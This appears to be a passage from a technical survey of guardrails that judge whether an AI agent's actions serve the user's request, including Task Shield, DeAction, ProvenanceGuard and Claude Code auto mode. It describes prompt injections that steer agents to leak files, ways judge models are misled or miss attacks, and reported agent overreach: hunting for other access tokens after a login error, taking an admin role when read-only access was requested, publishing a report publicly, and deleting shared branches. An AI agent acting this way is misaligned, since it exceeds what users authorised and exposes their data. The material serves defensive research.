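The declared goal removes part of this problem because the check doesn't have to infer from the agent's behaviour what the user wants. It can block the email under either explanation, since the user didn't ask for it. But the check still can't determine from the goal why the agent proposed the email, which affects what should happen next. A confused agent can continue once it has the right address, whereas an agent under an attacker's control may try another way to leak the report. Telling them apart requires evidence from outside the sequence of actions, such as whether the outsider's address came from a web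 page.

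## Asking a language model to judge the action

All the methods so far need someone to describe the agent's actions or write down the accepted plans, and nobody will do that for every program and website an agent might use. A judge model can work without either. It takes the user's request, a record of the run and the proposed action, as text or screenshots, and decides whether the action serves the request. It has learned from its training that people usually email a report as an attachment, so no one has to put that in a table. It can also read text that an attacker has planted on a web page. This text is evidence about why the agent acted, and a planner doesn't receive it.

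Microsoft offers a judge of this kind as a service called Task Adherence. A developer sends it the conversation so far, including the agent's planned tool calls, and the name and a short description of each tool. The service returns true or false and, if it detects a risk, a sentence of explanation. In one example from the documentation, a user asks the agent to write an email to a client about a missed deadline, and the agent plans to call `send_email`. Task Adherence flags the call because the user didn't ask the agent to send it. The developer then chooses whether to block the call or refer it to a person.

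For the sales report, the developer would supply the names and descriptions of eight tools, but not their preconditions, effects or costs. The judge has to infer those, and it has no fixed definition of "serves". Researchers have therefore tried to break the question into smaller ones.

### Comparing the action with the request

Jia, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *The Task Shield*, turn both the request and the agent's behaviour into lists of instructions:

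1. A language model extracts every instruction from the user's messages, including implied ones. These are the user's tasks.
2. It does the same for the agent's messages and tool calls, and for the results that tools return.
3. It scores each of these other instructions from 0 to 1 on how much it contributes to each user task, given the conversation so far.
4. If an instruction's scores add up to 0, Task Shield treats it as misaligned. It stops the tool call, or warns the agent about the tool result, and reminds the agent of the user's tasks.

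The scores give credit to intermediate steps such as opening the drive. But the check is lenient because only a total of 0 counts as misaligned. Sending the right report to an outsider would pass if the model scored it even 0.1 for contributing to "send the report".

Task Shield checks tool results to catch a planted instruction before the agent follows it. Sometimes, though, the user wants the agent to follow instructions it finds. In an example from Jia and colleagues, a user says "Complete my to-do list tasks", and the list includes paying the electricity bill and buying groceries. Both items contribute to the user's task, but so would any item an attacker added.

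Jia and colleagues tested Task Shield on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injections against assistants for travel, office work, banking and Slack. GPT-4o was both the agent and the judge. In a single run of each task, Task Shield cut the success rate of the strongest attack from 47.7 to 2.1 percent and raised the share of users' tasks that the agent completed under attack from 50.1 to 69.8 percent.

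Another approach uses the language model for goal recognition. InferAct, a method introduced by Fang, Zhu and Gurevych (2024) in *Preemptive Detection and Correction of Misaligned Actions in LLM Agents*, first asks a model what task the agent appears to be doing, given its actions and their results. Unlike the recognisers from planning research, the model doesn't choose from a list of candidate goals. A second prompt asks whether completing the inferred task would also complete the user's task. If not, and the agent may still be partway through, a third prompt asks whether the agent is on the right track.

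In one shopping example, the user wanted 66-by-66-inch blackout shades and the agent selected custom-sized ones. InferAct was the only method compared that detected the mismatch.

The completion test checks only whether completing the inferred task would also complete the user's task, not the reverse. Buying a grey vanity bench with metal legs fulfils a request for a vanity bench, so InferAct doesn't block an agent for settling details that the user left open. But the test also lets extra actions through. Suppose the agent has sent the report to Dana and now proposes to send it to the outsider. The inferred task would be "send the report to Dana and the outsider", and completing that also completes the user's task.

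InferAct runs only before actions marked as critical, such as clicking "Buy Now". For the sales report, these would be the two sending actions and the deletion. Fang and colleagues tested InferAct on shopping, household tasks and question answering, with GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-3-70B as judges. InferAct had the best balance of errors in eight of the nine combinations of task type and judge. GPT-4 Turbo sometimes added requirements that were not in the task. When the task was to heat an apple and put it in the fridge, its output raised the possibility that the agent should have sliced the apple first.

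### Checking in stages, with or without the screen

DeAction, the guardrail from Ning and colleagues, sends any step that its fast check doesn't approve to a longer analysis. There, the model has to answer four questions:

- Does the screen contain planted instructions?
- What does the action do? The agent may propose only a click at certain coordinates, so the model has to work out which button is there.
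- What will happen if the action runs?
- Do the action and its outcome fit the user's request?

If DeAction flags the action, it passes its analysis to the agent, which proposes another action. In live tests, DeAction flagged 16 percent of steps. In 78 percent of those cases, the agent found an alternative that DeAction accepted, usually on the first attempt.

The judge model has to look at the screen to answer these questions, so planted text can mislead it as well as the agent. In one failure, a user wanted to download a dataset by following a shared document. Someone had added an instruction to it to open ten terminals, and DeAction approved opening them as part of the download.

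According to Parker, Chrome's User Alignment Critic receives only metadata about the proposed action and no unfiltered web content, so text on a malicious page can't reach it directly. If the critic rejects an action, it sends feedback to the planning model, which can return control to the user after repeated failures. A variant of the critic also judges whether a new website is relevant to the task before the agent can visit it.

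The critic therefore has less information. Suppose the metadata for the sales report consisted of the tool, the recipient's address and the file name. The user wrote only "Dana", so the critic might not be able to tell whether the address belongs to her or came from a malicious page. Parker acknowledges this lack of context but argues that the critic's job is simpler. The post gives no error rates.

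A judge can also give more than a yes-or-no answer. *MetaPermit* (2026), an access-control system for agents, has a language model grade each tool as direct, prerequisite, supporting or misaligned. For the sales report, sending to Dana would be direct and opening the drive a prerequisite. Opening the report to check the month would be supporting, which the system defines as useful but not essential. This grade covers the information-gathering steps that the redundancy test rejected. If the software can't parse the model's answer, it treats the request as high-risk and misaligned.

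### How often the judges are right

Ning and colleagues compared Task Shield, InferAct and DeAction on MisActBench, their benchmark of 2,264 labelled steps from 558 runs. The runs include attacks on agents based on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 3.7, and OpenAI's computer-use model. In one mistake that the researchers inserted, an agent asked for a video's subtitles as a separate file extracts them and then deletes the video.

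The first number in each table cell is precision, the percentage of flagged actions that were misaligned. The second is recall, the percentage of misaligned actions that the method flagged.

| Judge model | Task Shield | InferAct | DeAction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 50.6 / 69.0 | 47.1 / 89.0 | 80.1 / 63.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.5 / 75.8 | 48.4 / 96.0 | 88.2 / 74.0 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 51.4 / 88.8 | 51.4 / 87.3 | 73.4 / 86.4 |
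| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 61.3 / 73.6 | 56.0 / 70.1 | 89.9 / 76.8 |

Since 44 percent of the steps are misaligned, a program that flagged every step would have a precision of 44 percent and a recall of 100 percent. InferAct with Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes close to those scores. Judging from the figures for GPT-5.1 Thinking, DeAction raised false alarms on about 7 percent of the legitimate steps, compared with 37 percent for Task Shield and 44 percent for InferAct. DeAction still missed nearly a quarter of the misaligned steps.

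The comparison somewhat favours DeAction. Ning and colleagues had to adapt the two older methods to screenshots, and they used only the part of Task Shield that checks the agent's own output. InferAct was designed to check a few critical actions rather than every click. DeAction's prompt also resembles the annotators' guide, and under both, interacting with an advertising pop-up counts as misaligned.

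DeAction had the most trouble detecting irrelevant actions. It caught 90 percent of the actions that followed malicious instructions, 74 percent of those that caused harm by mistake and 68 percent of those that were merely irrelevant. When it also had to name the category, it was right about 96 percent of the actions it attributed to malicious instructions, but only 41 percent of those it attributed to accidental harm. A judge can therefore provide some evidence of whether an agent is confused or under attack, mostly when the malicious text is visible on the screen.

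False alarms often occurred because DeAction misread the screen or interpreted the task too narrowly. In one case, it misidentified a click on the "Slide" menu as a click on "Window". In another, the user wanted to copy a code repository, which requires a terminal, and DeAction flagged the agent for closing a file window the agent didn't need.

The format of the history also affected the results. On a sample of 566 steps, GPT-5.1 Thinking did worst when it saw only the list of earlier actions. Adding screenshots helped, but replacing each screenshot with a short description of the action and what changed worked better. The descriptions averaged 41 tokens each, compared with more than 1,000 for a screenshot, and cut the time per step from 18 seconds to 11.

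On the same sample, the fast check alone took 4.2 seconds, but its precision was only 71 percent. The long analysis took 13.1 seconds when run on every step, and combining the two took 11.3 seconds with almost the same accuracy. In live use with GPT-5.1 Instant, the fast check approved 45 percent of steps, and DeAction added about 7 seconds to steps that took 28 seconds in total.

Those live tests included 50 tasks with prompt injections. DeAction reduced the attacks' success rate from 60 to 6 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 42 to 4 percent for OpenAI's agent and 32 to 2 percent for the open model OpenCUA-72B. On ordinary tasks, the agents' success rates went from 42.9 to 40.7 percent, 26.0 to 30.7 percent and 39.0 to 39.6 percent, respectively. The figures without DeAction came from a public leaderboard, so small differences may be due to the test set-up.

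The judge models in these tests date from 2025, and stronger ones have since appeared. Results also depend on the test. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) presents a newer benchmark of 324 actions, each labelled allowed, unrelated or unsafe. DeAction with Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 84 percent of the time on MisActBench but 58 percent of the time on OSGuard.

Much of that drop comes from having three labels instead of two. DeAction often labeled unsafe actions "unrelated", but a check would block the action under either label. The published precision and recall imply that DeAction let through about a fifth of the actions it should have stopped and blocked about a tenth of those it should have allowed. Its decisions to allow or block were therefore about 81 percent correct, close to the earlier figure, even though it had no history of the run, which OSGuard doesn't provide. By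 the same calculation, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best judge in the study with 79.9 percent on the three labels, let through only about a tenth of the actions it should have stopped.

For a harder test in OSGuard, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan changed the surroundings of ordinary computer tasks so that an easy shortcut would do damage. For example, the user asks the agent to clear their YouTube history, but the browser also holds other history that the agent should keep. No judge was right about more than 57 percent of the actions sampled from these tasks. Without a judge, an agent caused damage in 37.8 percent of 45 full tasks. With Gemini as the judge, it caused damage in 33.3 percent, and the share of tasks completed safely stayed at 62.2 percent. The judge corrected one unsafe run and stopped another, but it also stopped one that would have succeeded.

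### Tracing each tool call to its evidence

*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) presents ProvenanceGuard, a program that must find support for each part of a tool call in the request, the tools' documentation or the results of earlier calls. Provenance here means a record of where something came from. The program skips tools that only read information and examines the rest in three stages.

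The program first asks whether the tool suits the current subtask, which it takes from the agent's own plan. If a user asks the agent to request $30 from Daniel, a tool that sends Daniel money fails. Next, it asks where the tool's inputs came from. If *a* is the set of inputs, each a parameter *p* with a value *v*, and E(*q*, *h*) is the evidence in the request *q* and the history *h*, the condition is

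∀(*p*, *v*) ∈ *a* ∃*e* ∈ E(*q*, *h*): DerivedFrom(*p*, *v*, *e*).

The evidence doesn't have to contain the exact value. If the user owes two months' rent at $850 a month, a payment of $1,700 passes. The program exempts inputs that the agent is supposed to write, such as the body of an email, so it can't detect problems in that text.

In the last stage, the model checks whether the evidence also supports a different action. If it does, the program blocks the call so that the user can clarify. The program withholds the proposed action from the model during this check so that the model can't simply justify the agent's choice. This stage should catch the case of the two Danas, because the request supports an email to either of them. But applied literally, the rule would also block attaching the report, because pasting it has just as much support. A builder would have to tell the model which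 differences matter to the user.

She and colleagues tested 11 models with three methods: a direct prompt, a single prompt that asked about provenance, and the full program.

| | Direct prompt | One provenance prompt | ProvenanceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses, mostly vague requests | 44.3% | 14.7% | 2.1% |
| Misses, office tasks | 32.4% | 20.9% | 18.7% |
| False alarms, mostly vague requests | 10.9% | 12.0% | 14.5% |
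| Interventions in successful office runs | 31.2% | 36.8% | 13.0% |

Most of the large gain on vague requests comes from simply asking about provenance. The small rise in false alarms was not statistically significant, but with only 34 legitimate runs, the test could easily have missed a real increase. On office tasks, two strong models did slightly worse with the full program than with the direct prompt. GPT-5 missed 7.4 percent with the program and 2.3 percent with the direct prompt, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 19.5 percent and 13.1 percent. Separate stages seem to help weaker models most. The program made an average of 3.6 model calls per case and cost about 1.1 cents, compared with 0.3 cents for the direct prompt.

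ProvenanceGuard is not meant to stop attacks. If a web page contains an instruction to send the report to an outsider, the outsider's address appears in the history and therefore counts as evidence. The program also relies on the agent's plan, which by then might include sending the report to that address.

A check that treats every outside influence as suspicious can wrongly flag actions the user authorised. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) studied guards that look for attacks by measuring what shaped an action. In all 24 of its test cases, an authorised action looked more like an attack when one needed value came from a legitimate tool result instead of the user's request. An agent that looks up Dana's address also gets a needed value this way. The source of a value is useful evidence, but the check must still establish whether the user allowed the agent to rely on it.

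### Trying to prove the action wrong

A wrong action can have plenty of support. Oh, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents*, give the example of an agent that has to split a dinner bill among the people who attended. It can confirm the amount and find the guest list on the invitation, yet miss a message in which one guest cancelled. Their method, BlackSwan, looks for evidence against each action that would change something:

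1. Expect: the model states what the action should achieve.
2. Suspect: it lists specific ways in which the action could be wrong, each tied to a part of the code that the agent wants to run.
3. Test: it checks each suspicion against what it has already seen or looks up more information, without changing anything.

If the evidence confirms any suspicion, the agent must propose a different action. Before sending the sales report, the model might suspect that the file is last year's or that the address belongs to Dana the client, and it could open the file and the address book to check. An unresolved suspicion doesn't block the action, which is risky when sending an email, because it can't be taken back.

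The main tests used AppWorld, a set of simulated apps in which an agent handles everyday requests. On its 417 harder tasks, the open model Qwen3.5-27B completed 58.4 percent without verification and 84.7 percent with BlackSwan. The best competing method, ACCORD, which looks for evidence in favour of each action, reached 69.8 percent.

Oh and colleagues then varied the question and the timing separately, with the model's extended reasoning turned off:

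| Question | List fixed before testing | Formed during testing |
|---|---|---|
| How could the action be wrong? | 81.6% | 72.7% |
| What must be true for it to be right? | 76.0% | 72.6% |

Looking for errors made almost no difference unless the model had to state its concerns before checking them. One possible reason is that a model that raises and checks concerns at the same time tends to raise ones it can easily dismiss.

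BlackSwan rejected 54 percent of the actions it examined, while ACCORD rejected 8 percent. Some of those rejections were probably false alarms, but the benchmark mainly scores the finished task, so an unnecessary revision has little effect on the score. On three of the four models tested, adding BlackSwan made agents cost 1.5 to 9.4 times as much to run. The method can't resolve a truly ambiguous request and may keep flagging the same doubt. Oh and colleagues suggest asking the user when a doubt recurs.

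The agent's own model checks the action in a testing stage that continues from the agent's existing context. This works for ordinary mistakes. But if a prompt injection has already misled the agent, the injected text is still in the model's context during the check.

### When the judge sees a shortened record

Long runs don't always fit in a judge's input. Microsoft's service, for example, returns an error above 100,000 characters. Software may also hide details from the judge by combining several operations into one or by passing part of the job to another agent. *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?* (Sheshanarayana and Goli, 2026) tests whether a judge that is right about the full record of a run is still right when it sees less, using seven models and four benchmarks. The benchmarks consist mostly of recorded runs, not actions awaiting approval.

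When one entry replaced several operations, the judge gave a wrong verdict or no usable verdict in 31.0 percent of the cases it had judged correctly. The rate was 30.9 percent when another agent's work was hidden and 20.3 percent when an earlier part of the history was missing.

The prompt affected how the judges failed. With several operations combined, judges asked to answer directly gave a wrong verdict in 15.8 percent of cases and no verdict in 0.7 percent. Judges asked to decide first whether the evidence was sufficient gave a wrong verdict in 10.6 percent and no verdict in 24.0 percent. The second prompt is usually safer for checking an agent, because the software can ask the user or fetch more of the record when the judge gives no verdict, but it would also interrupt people far more often.

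Restoring the missing details corrected 85.5 percent of the failures, though not all of that was due to the details. In a smaller test with two models and two benchmarks, asking again with the same shortened record corrected 23 to 33 percent, restoring only the names of the actions corrected 34 to 54 percent, and restoring everything corrected 74 to 83 percent. A builder should therefore keep the full record and let the judge request the parts it needs.

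These results are compatible with DeAction's success using short descriptions. DeAction describes every step and what changed on the screen, whereas Sheshanarayana and Goli replaced the earlier part of the history with a marker that something was missing. A summary helps if it keeps the facts the verdict depends on. For the sales report, "opened a message and added a file" would be a poor summary because it leaves out which file.

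The format of an action can change the verdict even when no information is missing. In *ToolRosetta*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) rewrote the same tool calls as Python code and as shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system, and tested 11 guards on them. The error rates of frontier models changed by at most 3.4 percentage points. Four of the five specialised guards for agents raised far more false alarms on shell commands, with increases of 21 to 47 percentage points on AgentDojo. Converting each command back into a standard tool call before passing it to the guard removed the effect.

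Demirkiran and Ernstberger also tested the guards without the agent's explanation of its action. A further test on one guard indicated that it inferred intent from that explanation. This is a risk because an agent under an attacker's control can describe an email to the outsider as a necessary step towards reaching Dana.

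## Telling a legitimate unexpected step from overreach

Suppose the March report is in a folder that belongs to the finance team, and the agent can't open it. The agent could ask the folder's owner for access, or it could search the user's files for a colleague's password and log in with that. Neither step is in the table of eight actions or in the plan library, and both lead to the report. A check would block the request for access if it rejected every unexpected step, and would allow the use of the password if it accepted every useful one.

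### Five kinds of legitimate surprise

Most legitimate unexpected steps are prerequisites, information gathering, recovery from a failure, clean-up, or a better route that nobody foresaw. The three kinds of check handle them differently.

| Unexpected step | Planner with an action model | Plan library | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prerequisite: the agent requests access to the folder | Approves it if find_report has access as a precondition, and otherwise finds it redundant | Rejects it unless Fetch includes it | Approves it if the prompt counts prerequisites as part of the task |
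| Information gathering: it opens the report to check the month | Finds it redundant | Rejects it unless Fetch includes it | Approves it if the prompt allows for such steps |
| Recovery: the file is too large, so it compresses the file and attaches it again | Approves it only if the check knows that the first attempt failed | Rejects it, because the first attempt already filled the Insert step | Needs the error message to see why the agent is attaching twice |
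| Clean-up: it deletes the compressed copy after sending | Finds it redundant, because Dana already has the report | Rejects it unless a method ends with clean-up | May call it irrelevant or mistake it for deleting the report |
| Better route: it copies the report to a folder that Dana already uses | Approves it if the action model includes copying | Rejects it | Can approve it, but has to guess whether the user would mind |

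A builder can fix several of these false alarms without loosening the test. When the drive refuses access, the software can add "access granted" to the preconditions of find_report, which makes requesting access a necessary step. If the check reads the real state from the mail program after every action, it detects that the message is still empty and counts a second attempt as useful. A library can likewise mark a step as done only when the action succeeds. For clean-up, the goal can include the condition that no files the agent created remain. Deleting the compressed copy then serves the goal, but deleting the user's own report still doesn't.

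Prompts for judge models need to call for leniency, since some of DeAction's false alarms came from too narrow a view of the task. *Think Twice Before You Act* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Tool-Guard, a defence against attackers who hide instructions in the descriptions of tools. In one of its two checks, a model judges whether a tool could accomplish the task or gather information for it, with instructions to answer yes unless the tool is completely unrelated. The other check is whether the tool's inputs come from the request or from earlier results. With GPT-4o on the AgentDojo benchmark, Tool-Guard cut the attacks' success rate from 43.3 to 2.1 percent, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 76.3 to 72.2 percent.

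Even these lenient checks rejected some legitimate tasks, such as summarising an article that Bob had posted and sending it to Alice, or finding and deleting the largest file on a drive. Shi and colleagues think the model confused these tasks with the attacks, which included forwarding emails to an outsider. Yet the colleague's password would probably pass both checks, because the agent needs it for the task and it appears in the results of an earlier search.

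### Formal repairs and what they let in

HTN planning has a standard technique, called task insertion, for allowing actions that no method mentions. The planner breaks the task down using its methods and may then add any other actions, as long as the whole sequence can run. According to Behnke and colleagues, task insertion makes it decidable whether a plan exists, whereas the search in an ordinary HTN may never end. Verifying a complete sequence is still NP-complete.

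With insertion, the sales report library accepts the request for access, the month check and the second attachment. It also accepts the email to the outsider, for the reason discussed with Zhang and colleagues' similar proposal. Less obviously, insertion weakens rules about order, because the library can still make sure that certain steps happen but can no longer rule out others. Suppose the library requires approval before send_to_Dana. The planner can insert one send_to_Dana before the approval and use a second one, after the approval, as the required step.

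A builder can limit insertion to a list of actions, such as opening a file, searching the address book and requesting access. This rules out the email to the outsider, but it also removes the general guarantee that the planner's search will end, because an empty list makes the problem an ordinary HTN problem, which has no such guarantee. Allowing every action that only reads data would still permit the search for a colleague's password.

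Another repair treats a surprising action as noise. Sohrabi, Riabov and Udrea (2016), in *Plan Recognition as Planning Revisited*, wanted to recognise goals from unreliable sensors. They let the planner discard an observation that doesn't fit, at a price, and minimise

cost of the plan + 2 × missing observations + 4 × discarded observations.

A missing observation is something the plan makes true that the observer should have seen but didn't. The experiments used weights of 2 and 4. The method generates many plans and, for each goal, adds up the probabilities of the plans that reach it.

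They tested this by adding two false observations to sequences of about 16 observations. Their method gave the true goal at least a 5 percent probability, or ranked it first, in 79 percent of problems with one planner and 46 percent with another. Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 method did so in 35 percent. A check made during a run would have to drop the penalty for missing observations, because the agent's future steps would all count as missing.

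Discarding observations, like the linear program's setting for unreliable sensors, can let a seriously damaging action pass. Suppose the action model records that deletion removes the file, and the agent deletes the report before attaching it. No plan for Dana can include that deletion, so a planner without the repair would reject it. With the repair, the planner discards the deletion for a penalty of 4, plans the usual five actions and returns a total of 9. Its plan attaches a file that no longer exists, because the planner treats a discarded observation as something that never happened. That assumption makes sense for readings from a faulty sensor but not for a log of actions that ran.

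The check can avoid this by counting the action's effects and ignoring only its lack of purpose. It then plans from the state after the deletion, finds no way to get Dana the report, and blocks the action. The email to the outsider still gets through, because the agent can still send Dana the report in one step and the email adds at most the same 4 as opening the report to check the month. A builder could set a low penalty for reading and a very high one for sending data out, but choosing those penalties amounts to deciding what the agent may do.

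Recognisers can also allow for agents that waste effort. *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents* (Masters and Sardina, 2019) proves that Ramírez and Geffner's formula, which was meant to do this, can give a goal a higher probability as the agent's behaviour becomes less sensible. Suppose the only candidate goals are getting the report to Dana and deleting it. The agent has opened the drive, found the report, opened a message and attached the report. These steps add 0 to the cost of the first goal and 2 to the cost of the second, so with *b* = 1 and equal priors, the first goal gets a probability of 0.81. If the agent also opens three unrelated files, the extra costs rise to 3 and 5 and the probability rises to 0.88, although opening those files is not evidence for either goal.

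Their correction replaces the likelihood with exp(−*b*Δ), where Δ is the extra cost, and lowers *b* when the agent is inefficient:

*b* = (max over *G* of c(*G*) / c(*G*, *O*))^γ.

Here c(*G*) is the lowest cost of reaching *G* by any plan, and c(*G*, *O*) is the lowest cost by a plan that includes the observed actions. The ratio is 1 if the actions fit an optimal plan for at least one goal. The constant γ, which is 2 in the paper's examples, controls how quickly confidence falls. In the sales report example, *b* is 1 before the agent opens the unrelated files and (5/8)² ≈ 0.39 afterwards, and the probability of Dana's goal falls from 0.88 to 0.69. In one of the paper's examples, an agent on a grid keeps circling back to the same point. By its tenth visit, the probability of the leading goal among three has fallen from 0.98 to 0.34.

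This caution suits an agent that is exploring, but it also helps one that is hiding its goal. Suppose an agent attaches the report and emails it to the outsider. Under the corrected formula, that run is about 2.7 times as likely if the goal is to send the report to the outsider as if the goal is to send it to Dana. If the agent first opens ten unrelated files, the ratio falls to about 1.1. A check that blocks only at a ratio of 2 or more would then allow the email, but one that blocks at any ratio above 1 would still stop it, because the correction never changes how the goals rank.

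Masters and Sardina suggest using a low efficiency ratio as a warning that the agent may need human attention. When the declared goal is the only one on the list, the ratio has the same weakness as a cost allowance: it is higher for emailing the outsider before Dana than for pasting the report. Masters and Sardina's earlier shortcut ignores the route, so it doesn't account for detours.

None of these repairs distinguishes requesting access from using the colleague's password. Both lead to the same file, and using the password is quicker because the agent doesn't have to wait for an answer.

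### Useful steps the user never allowed

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. In manual mode, it asks the user to approve most commands and changes. Auto mode replaces most of these requests with a language model that classifies each action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, says the company designed auto mode largely to address "overeager" behaviour, in which the agent understands the goal but takes more initiative than the user would approve.

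Under its instructions, the classifier must decide whether the user authorised the action, and a connection with the user's goal is not enough. Anything the agent chooses on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

In one incident, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a program's code, and copies may exist on the user's computer and on a server shared with colleagues. The agent listed the branches on the server and issued a command to delete those whose names matched a pattern. If a program had translated the goal as "no old branches remain", this deletion would have passed even the necessity test. Auto mode would block it because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local copies.

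In another incident, the agent got a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files and environment variables (settings that programs can read) for other access tokens. A token would have let it continue, but someone might have issued that token for a different task. Auto mode would block the search. The legitimate step would have been to ask the user for access first.

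A step can also give the user what they asked for and much more. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case where a user requested read-only access to billing data and the agent chose a role with full administrative control. In a second case, similar to the sales report example, the agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode stopped both actions. The second case began with a failure, as the search for tokens did, so software should closely check how an agent recovers from errors.

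### What the classifier sees and what it misses

Most actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code lets the agent read files, search text and edit files inside the current project without a classifier check. The classifier checks shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project, unless a narrow user rule allows them. Auto mode ignores broader rules, such as permission to run any Python script, because they would let the riskiest commands through unchecked. Letting text searches skip the classifier leaves a small gap, since an agent could find a password that way, although it would probably need a shell command or web request to use it.

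Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue for a bad action, and the tools' results because they may contain an attacker's instructions. The classifier made more errors on overeager actions when it received the explanations and results. When it received only the tool calls, without the user's messages, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions the user had clearly requested.

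With the results removed, the classifier can't determine whether an agent that proposes to cancel a job found the job number in a search or made it up. It also lacks the error message that would explain why an agent is compressing a report and attaching it again.

Delegation can make an unauthorised task look authorised. When one agent delegates part of its task to another, the second agent receives the instruction as if it came from the user. Auto mode therefore checks the instruction at the handover, while the user's words are still available for comparison. It then reviews the second agent's actions before the results return to the first.

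The classifier works in two stages. The first outputs only yes or no and is instructed to lean towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second reasons about the same input before deciding.

| | False alarms on 10,000 real tool calls | Misses on 52 real overeager actions | Misses on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

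On the real calls, the second stage cuts false alarms from about 850 to about 40, but it lets through about five of the 52 overeager actions that the first stage had caught. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. An Anthropic employee refused each of the 52 actions or someone flagged it later, so the sample leaves out any harm that nobody noticed.

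In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved. It found apparent approval in the conversation but didn't check whether that approval covered the action. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, hasn't approved a force-push, which can overwrite the shared history of the code. Approving an action once doesn't approve similar actions later. In the sales report example, "send Dana whatever she needs" could be mistaken for approval to email her the whole finance folder. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the classifier's prompt, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

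Models can do much better when the evidence of permission is explicit. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept each operation the same and changed only the evidence that someone had authorised it, such as the scope or status of a grant. Two of the eight systems they tested judged all 160 cases correctly. A third, Qwen3Guard, which checks for harmful content instead of permission, allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden operations. These cases set out who had granted what to whom, which people rarely do when they ask an agent for help. So the hard part for auto mode is probably working out what a loosely worded request covers.

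Requiring a second reviewer to agree can make decisions worse. Jing and colleagues tested this on 1,215 requests based on public access-control examples. The second reviewer, also a model, prevented one wrong approval but rejected 171 requests that the user was entitled to make.

Fixed rules can't replace this judgment either. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined security rules that developers had written for Claude Code in ordinary language. Claude Code's built-in controls could enforce an estimated 16.6 percent of all the rules and 6.9 percent of those about authorisation and approval. The estimates were automatic, and a comparison with human labels suggested that the overall figure was too high. A permission rule can match a command or a file path, but it can't enforce "never commit secrets", because that depends on what the file contains.

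### Comparing auto mode with human reviewers

Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers in August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it has been the built-in starting mode on every plan since version 2.1.283. A project's own settings file can't turn it on, so downloading someone else's code doesn't enable auto mode.

To support the change, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study. At some point in each session, the software changed the text of one permission request to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the text changed. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6 percent), while auto mode blocked 937 of them (89 percent). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers refused 6 that auto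 mode allowed. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

The study is good evidence that people stop reading repeated requests, but weaker evidence about careful reviewers. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose from a bad command, although they knew they were being evaluated. The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas judging the 52 overeager actions depended on knowing what the user had agreed to. The comparison didn't measure how often either side refused a legitimate command. Anthropic acknowledged in March that auto mode may be a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

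Data from real sessions supports this. In May and June 2026, Anthropic had a model rate the harm in sessions that its safety system had flagged, and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing different kinds of work.

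Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier against attackers by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real programming sessions. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work. The share of all attacks that the classifier missed fell from 12 to 7 percent. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed and missed about 2 percent of those the old version had caught. The added facts help determine how far consent extends, because sending code to the team's private repository may be routine while sending it to a public one is a leak.

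In a separate evaluation by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. The average success rate was only 0.09 percent even with all permission checks off, so this result mainly reflects the models' own resistance to the attacks and is little evidence of how well the classifier works.

### From two tests to a decision

A check can ask about purpose and permission separately and then combine the answers:

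1. Test the purpose. The step should bring about something the goal needs, answer a question the agent has to settle, repair a failure, or remove something the agent left behind. A step with no purpose can still run if it only reads data that the user has opened to the agent.
2. Test the permission. Compare the operation, the object, the recipient and the extent with the user's request, any standing limits and earlier approvals. An approval for one file or one occasion doesn't cover the next.
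3. Allow the step if it passes both tests. Refuse it if it breaks a fixed limit or if the agent has a safer way to continue. Ask the user if the step is useful, the permission is unclear and no safer way exists.

For the sales report, this gives the following decisions.

| Proposed step | Purpose | Permission | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the report to check the month | Confirms that it is the right file | The user named the file | Allow |
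| Ask the folder's owner for access | Makes the report available | The owner can say no | Allow |
| Log in with a colleague's password | Makes the report available | Nobody gave the agent the password | Refuse, and suggest asking the owner |
| Create a link that anyone can open | Gives Dana the report | The user named only Dana | Refuse, and suggest attaching the file |
| Delete the compressed copy | Removes what the agent left behind | The agent created it | Allow |
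| Delete the original report | None | None | Refuse |
| Email Dana a redacted version because the mail system blocks the original | Gets her most of the report | The user may need her to have all of it | Ask |

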